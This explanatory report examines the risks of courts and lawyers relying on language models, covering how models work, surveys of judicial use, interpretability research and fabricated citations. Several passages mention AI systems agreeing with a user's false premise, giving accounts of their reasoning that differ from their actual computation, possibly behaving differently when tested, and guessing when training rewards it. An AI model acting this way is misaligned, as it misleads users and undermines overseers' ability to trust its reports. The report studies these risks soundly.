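# Reliability risks of using language models in legal decisions

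## What courts and lawyers use language models for, and how the models work

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on such models, as do the AI features in the search tools of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. Lawyers began using the technology after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and judges and their staff followed. They use it mostly for research and paperwork, and occasionally to help interpret a legal text or decide a case.

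Language models appeal to courts partly because of heavy workloads. Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, according to Harvard Law School. The models have also become good at legal work. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in roughly 75% of comparisons.

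The main worry is that courts may base decisions about people's liberty and property on a language model's output without a reliable way to tell whether it is correct. A model can write a wrong citation, interpretation or conclusion as fluently as a right one, and nobody, including its developers, can fully trace how it arrived at either.

### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "court" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "estoppel" may be two or three. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the tokens so far. This calculation produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, a couple of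 thousand times for a three-page memo.

Developers set the parameters by training. In the first stage, they run the model over an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and published court opinions, and score its prediction of each next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty depends only on *p*, not on whether the text is true. True sentences often resemble the training text, which is a large part of why the method works, but many false sentences resemble it too.

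Language models do not search as a database would, as Klapper writes in *How Large Language Models Work*, a short guide for administrative law judges. The guide also says that models compress what they learn into abstractions and do not memorise it. The claim about memory is a little too strong, since models can reproduce passages that recur often enough in their training text, such as famous lines from famous opinions.

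After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now automate much of this process. Another model may grade the answers against written instructions, or a program may check whether a calculation is correct, though few legal questions can be checked this way.

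Training on approval can also reward agreement with the user. Ho and Martin found an example when they asked a model oral-argument questions from *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. One question misdescribed an earlier Supreme Court case, and the model accepted the description and based its argument on it.

Since late 2024, leading models have also written out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on many problems with known solutions, reinforcing the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Writing out the steps lets a model try one and discard it, which helps a good deal on long problems. This text consists of predicted tokens like the rest of the output, so a reader cannot assume that it shows how the model reached its answer.

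Legal products usually add retrieval, in which software searches a database of cases and gives the model the results along with the question. An agent is a model that can use tools to run searches, open documents and execute code in a loop, where each result is used in the next step.

### Why the same question can get different answers

When asked whether a tomato is a vegetable, a model might give "vegetable" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its answer and "fruit" 0.3. The software normally picks the word at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. About three runs in ten will then begin with "fruit", and the rest of the answer, including the reasons, will continue from that word.

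A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "vegetable" rises to about 0.84 at *T* = 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

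Even that does not guarantee a stable answer. Providers process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Providers also replace the model behind a product, sometimes without changing the product's name. The probabilities depend on every token in the prompt, so a change of wording that any lawyer would think trivial can alter them.

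Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, measured how much this matters by putting 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that she found answers changed over time and with irrelevant context. For example, telling a model that "Red is the best color in the world" affected its answer about the tomato. Models can converge on clear questions, such as whether a car is a vehicle, but this is of little help to courts because people seldom litigate such questions.

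### Precedent, citation and ordinary meaning

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), a family of importers sued to recover the duty they had paid on tomatoes, because an 1883 law taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The US Supreme Court accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but ruled for the tax collector because people commonly called tomatoes vegetables and ate them with dinner, not as dessert.

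A decided case of this kind is a precedent. Lower courts in the same system must follow it, and courts elsewhere may find it persuasive. Only the holding is binding, meaning the court's ruling on the point it had to decide. In this case, the holding was that tomatoes counted as vegetables under that tariff. The opinion also mentions in passing that cucumbers and peas are botanically fruits, but that remark is not binding.

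A lawyer might cite a case as 149 U.S. 304, 307 (1893). The case begins on page 304 of volume 149 of the official reports, and page 307, called the pinpoint, is supposed to support the lawyer's claim. A citation to a real case can still mislead if the court held something different from what the lawyer says or if the cited page does not address the point.

The Court in *Nix* relied on ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. Judges commonly start with it unless the text defines a word or uses it as a technical term. Textualists, who put the wording of a law ahead of its supposed purpose, rely on ordinary meaning most and ask what the words meant when the legislature enacted them. They have usually used dictionaries and their own sense of the language to decide, and Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta has proposed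 language models as an additional aid.

Any such aid needs to be both reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose that a court puts the tomato question to a model a thousand times, in several equivalent wordings, and gets "vegetable" every time. The method is reliable, but it may not be valid. The court wanted to know how ordinary people used the word in 1883, and the model may simply be repeating the Supreme Court's answer in *Nix v. Hedden*, which a great many web pages retell. Another thousand runs would not expose this problem, but comparing the answer with independent evidence of how people spoke might. Validity is hardly worth testing until a method is reliable, because an answer that changes when somebody praises the colour red is a poor measure of how people used the word.

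### How many judges and lawyers use them

The best figures for judges come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The judges favoured legal products over general chatbots, with 38.4% having used Westlaw's AI research features and 28.6% having used ChatGPT.

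In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna described the survey as the first, to the team's knowledge, to use a random sample of federal judges. Random sampling is an advantage, but fewer than a quarter of the sample replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI, the share of users in the sample would drop to about 14%. That figure is implausible, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied. Only six responses came from the appeals courts, whose rulings bind the most other judges.

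Some of the replies were also inconsistent. When a later question asked what judges used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using a listed tool. Some judges did not know whether their staff used AI. One answered, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." A third of respondents permitted AI use in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. About 45% said that court administrators had provided no training.

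About half of judges and law clerks in American state courts use AI for legal research, according to *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a joint study by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). The whole survey had 116 respondents, many of them administrators and other staff. Thomson Reuters also sells AI research tools to courts. Unlike the federal judges, these respondents mostly used public platforms such as ChatGPT.

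Practising lawyers appear to be further along in adopting AI. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common purpose.

Figures from other countries are older and count different things. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) surveyed court personnel who had volunteered for a 50-hour AI course in 2024. About a third used AI for work when the course began, as did nearly half of those who answered at the end. More than 80% of users relied on free versions, which may share what users type with third parties. The paper also summarises a late 2023 UNESCO survey of 563 judges, lawyers and other legal professionals from 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools at work, half of them only sporadically.

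In 2024, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) surveyed judges and court staff. About half of those who replied had tried generative AI, though not necessarily for court work. Most of these users used it rarely, and most did not tell colleagues or superiors. If people elsewhere are as discreet, surveys that ask judges about AI use in their own chambers will tend to undercount it. Official adoption in Brazil has grown since then, and CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 82 generative AI projects in the country's courts.

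### From organising a record to proposing an outcome

The uses differ in how much harm a mistake can do and in how easily somebody would notice it. Organising a record, such as by transcribing a hearing, building a chronology or summarising the filings, is a low-stakes use. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Copilot on their own computer system since April 2025. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using it in a reported decision, to summarise the parties' documents. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described using it to look for internal inconsistencies in draft judgments. Mistakes in these tasks can still do harm, because a judge who relies on a summary that omits a crucial letter will decide the case without considering that letter.

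Legal research is the most common use among the federal judges, at 30%, and they put the figure for others in their chambers at about 40%. Some of this research happens under time pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli told a conference he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

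The gain from using these systems can be large. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page appendix listing federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. Ho and Martin gave the same task to STARA, a statutory research system from Stanford's RegLab. In under an hour, it found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of the additions came from a provision that the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after the dissent.

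In a second trial, Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, whether a federal agency had properly answered public objections when it rescinded its environmental-review regulations. In 18 minutes the agent located a docket of 88,800 comments, processed more than 500,000 words of them and produced a memorandum with pinpoint citations. Ho and Martin then inspected the agent's steps and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the finished memorandum could not have known which objections were missing.

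Few of the federal judges reported using language models to draft documents filed in cases (1.8%), though more used them to draft letters, emails and articles (7.3%). NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* describes interviews in late 2025 with 13 state and federal judges who were early adopters. They mainly used AI for lower-risk jobs such as planning talks and transcribing meeting notes, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some had tried drafting opinions with AI, but only after deciding the case themselves.

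Using a model for interpretation carries higher stakes, because its answer about a disputed word can decide who wins. Asking it for the outcome itself carries even higher stakes. Of the 110 federal judges who answered the question on uses, five said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two ticked "make decisions", which could cover anything from a scheduling order to a final judgment. According to Sargeant, the Scottish courts service has ruled out AI for judicial decision-making for now, while Ho and Martin report that South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing.

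## What developers do and do not know about how their models reach an answer

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and a judge asks a language model whether the ban covers electric scooters. The model answers that it does. If the losing party asks why, the developer may be unable to explain the answer (scientific opacity), may refuse to disclose relevant facts (commercial opacity), or may have since replaced the model (temporal opacity). Disclosure could resolve commercial opacity and much of temporal opacity, but not scientific opacity.

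Companies create commercial opacity when they keep training data, settings and instructions secret, which they can do even with fairly simple tools. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such scores, that its maker publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum of facts about the defendant. The company could remove this opacity by publishing the formula.

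Developers of language models publish reports on them, some hundreds of pages long, but they decide what goes in. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Temporal opacity arises when a provider changes a product without telling its users. Carissa Chen found that models' answers to legal questions changed over time, so a party who appeals may get a different answer from the one the judge saw. If the provider announced each change, the party would at least know that the model had changed. The party could rerun the question on the old version only if the provider had kept it.

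Even if companies published everything about their models, scientists would still not fully understand how the models reach an answer. Alibaba, Google and Meta have released all the parameters of some of their Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Anyone with the hardware can record every step of the calculation, but researchers who do so still disagree about how well they understand it. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, objects to the term "black box" because it conflates a lack of access with a lack of scientific understanding. Most courts and lawyers face both problems, since they use commercial products that show them only the input and output text.

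### Why knowing every number does not explain an answer

Developers choose a model's architecture (the fixed procedure for combining parameters with text), the broad type of training data and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. They have every parameter and can record every intermediate result. With the same software, hardware and settings, they could in principle replay an answer exactly. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but added that they did not understand why the mathematics produced the behaviour they saw.

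A language model has no readable line of code that states how it applies the park ban. If a programmer had written an ordinary program to apply the ban, the code might contain a line that counts anything with a motor as a vehicle. A lawyer could find that line, see why the program banned the scooter, and predict without running the program that it would also ban a motorised wheelchair.

Nobody wrote such a line for the language model. Training adjusted billions of numbers together to make the next token more probable, and none of them is labelled "motor" or "purpose of the ban". Replaying the computation would show that a very long series of multiplications and additions gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but not whether the motor affected the answer or how the model would answer about the wheelchair.

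Even a complete wiring diagram of a much smaller system can leave such questions open. Henry points out that biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does and why.

### Finding meaningful parts and tracing the steps

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches an answer by looking for parts of its calculation that correspond to something a person can understand, measuring how those parts affect one another, and then changing some of them to see whether the output changes as expected.

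Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. A neuron in a language model combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that activation, to the running calculation. Researchers who studied image models early on found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. But when Anthropic's researchers studied language models in 2021, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

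In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes how researchers got around the problem using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that re-expresses the activations as combinations of cleaner "features", only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences the output. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million features were at most 3% of the total.

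Circuit tracing follows features from the question to the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activated "Austin". The trace shows that the model went through an intermediate step, Texas, that the question doesn't mention. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes another trace, of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, but it described its method as ordinary digit-by-digit addition.

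A trace of this kind could help a court by showing whether a model calls a tomato a vegetable because of *Nix v. Hedden* or because of how people ordinarily use the word. But Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

In 2026 several teams went back to studying neurons, partly because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model being studied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons a model used to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They changed the model's output by adjusting the neurons that handled the intermediate steps.

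In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both share. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that count positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

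A month later, Goodfire published measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step in the parts of the model they studied. This raised the model's loss, the average −log *p* penalty used in training, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. That test compared activating passages with random text, which is easier than telling them from similar passages that do not activate the neuron.

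Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in a Llama model that was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron added the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

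Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. Researchers therefore cannot look up where a model keeps the holding of *Nix v. Hedden* and check it. Being able to read a neuron would not guarantee a correct answer either, because a neuron that adds "John" could presumably help produce the name of a real case or an invented one.

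### How much of a model researchers understand

Other researchers doubt that the neuron results change much. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

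Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Similarly, a lawyer may know what every word in a tax code means and still be unable to say how the code applies to a particular merger.

A very large number of parts also matter at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At the largest model's rate, a 2,000-token memo would involve more than 570 million activations. Researchers could reasonably ignore most of them when explaining one sentence, but they would first have to work out which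 ones.

The 2.9% limit is an average over a great deal of text, most of which is easy to predict, so a simplified account of a model could meet the limit and still leave out whatever makes the model misread an unusual exception in a statute.

Developers have been candid about how little they know. In 2025 Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, like an MRI scan. Anthropic's goal was for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

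In later statements, Amodei retracted nothing he had said about the limits and expressed more worry about time. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing role in building its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

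Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

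The narrower aims may well prove useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours deliberately trained into a model. A similar audit might one day reveal that a legal product favours landlords over tenants. It would not give a losing party a full explanation of how the model reached a particular answer, and two of the leading research teams no longer treat full explanations as their main goal.

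### The argument from opacity to unreliability

If nobody has a causal account of how a model reaches its answers, nobody can work out from its design where it will fail. Confidence in the model must then come from testing it. Tests cover only a sample of possible questions, so the model may fail on the ones that nobody tried. Critics of using models in court often leave out these steps when they argue that nobody should rely on a model that nobody can explain.

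A tester who has asked a language model about scooters, bicycles and skateboards cannot calculate its answer for a wheelchair the way an engineer who understands a bridge can calculate how it will behave under a new load. The tester can only ask the model, and the answer may change with the wording of the question.

If a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 correct answers, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. That may be lower than many lawyers' error rates, but the figure holds only if future questions come from the same pool as the test questions. Litigation keeps producing questions from outside that pool, because legislatures pass new laws and people seldom go to court over easy points.

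Henry adds that passing tests proves nothing if a model can recognise a test and behave differently. This is a serious concern when testers are looking for deception, but the claim is too strong for most legal work, because there is no evident reason why a model would read a park ban correctly in a test and wrongly in court.

The argument does not show that opaque tools make more mistakes than transparent ones. The Public Safety Assessment, another American risk score, adds up nine factors with rounded weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including this one and COMPAS. The review measured how well each tool separated people who went on to offend or miss court from those who did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge who understands every step of such a score can still get a mediocre prediction,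 but can see which facts the score leaves out and so guess when it will be wrong.

The argument is also much weaker when somebody can check the answer without knowing how the model produced it. If a model finds a precedent, a lawyer can read the case. Opacity matters more when the output is hard to check independently, as with a summary of a record that nobody else has read or a judgment about how people ordinarily use a word.

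### Human judges are opaque too

Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain either, and judges may not know what influenced them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi formally compare risk predictions made by tools and judges. They write a tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is recorded information such as age and criminal history. A judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant facts the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner in court.

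The noise term is the best argument for using machines, since a fixed formula always gives the same score for the same inputs. But language models have their own *ε*, because their answers can vary with random sampling and irrelevant wording. Even for simpler tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons with human judgment give mixed results, and that introducing the tools has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

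Judges are opaque too, so opacity alone cannot be a reason to trust them and distrust models. But some of the ways courts deal with the opacity of judges depend on judges making different mistakes. Suppose each of a hundred judges has an independent 5% chance of misreading a clause. On average, five will get it wrong, and their conflict with the other 95 gives an appeals court a reason to step in. Now suppose all hundred follow one model that has a 5% chance of misreading the clause. The expected number of errors is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all hundred judges are wrong together, and no conflicting decision would reveal the mistake.

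Judges can make the same mistakes too, because they share textbooks and habits of thought, and a model that responds to small changes in wording will not mislead every user in the same way. A developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which is impossible with a hundred judges. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is less likely when courts agree.

Judges also have to give reasons. The parties can challenge the published reasons, a higher court can reverse the decision, and lawyers can hold the judge to those reasons in the next case. An appeal does not depend on reconstructing the judge's thinking, so these checks apply even if the written reasons are a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning also often departs from the computation behind its answer. A model's reasons can play the same part as a judge's only if a judge has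 tested them and adopts them as the court's own.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and the AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that these safeguards may not work in practice, because false but fluent output hides how a system reached its result and overreliance stops people from questioning it. She recommends strong restraint across legal work, including drafting. Opacity alone does not justify restraint that broad, because a lawyer can check a draft line by line. Her argument is more persuasive for systems that influence a verdict or a sentence.

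### The comparison with medicine

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists are still unsure how it works. Patients accept such drugs because trials have shown that they help. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and in 2026 he called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models. If trial results can justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown, test results should be able to justify using a language model in court without knowing how it reaches an answer.

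This is a good argument against banning every opaque tool, but it sets a demanding standard. A drug trial typically assigns patients at random to the drug or an alternative and measures an outcome that matters to the patients. Regulators then approve the drug for particular conditions and doses. Courts have little evidence of this kind about language models. In the blinded study, contract law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues', which is encouraging, but experts can prefer an answer that contains a mistake.

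Outcomes are also harder to measure in law. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant is arrested again, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the correctness of a legal opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. Doctors eventually learn about many of a drug's side effects, whereas a tenant who loses a home because a judge misread a statute may never learn of the mistake.

A pill stays chemically the same after its trial, but a language model's provider may replace the model within months, and people use the same model for tasks nobody tested it on. A court that wanted to rely on trials, as medicine does, would need evidence about a particular version of a model doing a particular task, and new evidence when either changed.

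Unlike patients, who can usually refuse a drug, litigants cannot refuse the judge's choice of research tool, so they depend on the judge to answer for the result. When a model finds a precedent, the judge can do this fairly easily by reading it. But to answer for Claude Fable 5's memorandum on the environmental-review comments, a judge would have to know which comments the agent never opened.

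## How models produce false legal authority, with and without a database

Language models can cite court decisions that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find cases that would stop a court from dismissing their client's injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written, presenting it as copies of the opinions.

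Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata* and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). An Australian court had found fictitious authorities in a filing a month before *Mata*, but *Mata* made the problem widely known.

Hallucination, the usual term for false authority produced by a model, covers two different failures. Fabricated authority is a nonexistent case, statute or quotation that a model presents as real. Misrepresented authority is a real source that a model cites for something that is not in it. The filings in *Mata* contained both.

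### Why a model invents a case

Legal citations have a regular form, such as 149 U.S. 304 (1893) for *Nix v. Hedden*, and models learn regular forms well. A model trained on many citations can produce a new one that looks right. But the correct numbers for a case can't be worked out from the citation form or the case's name.

Suppose a model is drafting a brief and has just written the name of a case. The next token will almost certainly be part of a volume number, because that is what follows a case name in court documents. If the training text included this citation thousands of times, nearly all the probability will fall on the right number. If the text included it once, the probability may be spread thinly over hundreds of numbers. The model picks one either way, and the reader sees three digits with no sign of how uncertain the choice was. The model then adds a court and a year that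 fit the number.

The same thing can happen one step earlier, when the model produces the case name. A brief about an injured airline passenger needs an airline case at certain points, and "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", one of the invented cases in *Mata*, is a plausible name for one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a real but unrelated case from 2008, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. The model may have combined parts of that name with an airline's, but nobody can tell from the output whether it did.

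*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models would make such errors even if their training text contained no mistakes. The paper starts with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid, using a test set that is half true statements and half random falsehoods. A model that writes statements must in effect make this judgment about everything it could write. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, if possible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

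Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Their example is birthdays, and the volume and page of a case are much the same. For such facts they prove, with at least 99% probability, that

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here err is the rate of false answers after the first stage of training. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. The second and third terms are close to zero when there is plenty of data and there are many possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

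The reasoning builds on a method from Alan Turing, and a version of the result appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. The share of sightings that are of species seen only once estimates the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear, and a model that answers questions about those can only guess.

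Case law fits this description, because lawyers cite a few decisions constantly and most decisions rarely. The theorem does not give an error rate for legal citations, which would require counting how often each case appears in a model's training text. The theorem also does not show that false citations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers in a fixed list, reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up.

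### Why training can reward a guess

In principle, further training could teach a model to admit that it does not know a citation. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where *p* is 1/365. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

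OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Although o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, the newer model is plainly better for a lawyer who wants a citation, because it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

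Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should give a citation only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Lawyers might want an even higher threshold, because a false citation can hurt a client far more than spending a few minutes looking up a case. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

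Tests do not themselves change a model's parameters, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the argument depends on developers training models to do well on such tests or using similar rewards in training. Experiments support the claim about rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers made models more accurate but stopped them from ever declining to answer, which led to many false answers.

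Models often learned quickly to decline every question when "I don't know" earned a fixed reward. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, every attempt at a hard question may be wrong, so "I don't know" gets the highest reward and is reinforced. The problem seems solvable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

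In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models abstain on a legal task. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion with the holding of a cited case removed, and asked the model to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the correct answer. Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

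These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested four models built to return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong holding on 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had one. The general models abstained on less than 8% of those.

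### How often models cite cases that do not exist

The most useful measurements of change over time come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The Princeton researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each version was once the default for free users, so self-represented litigants and many lawyers probably used it. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener.

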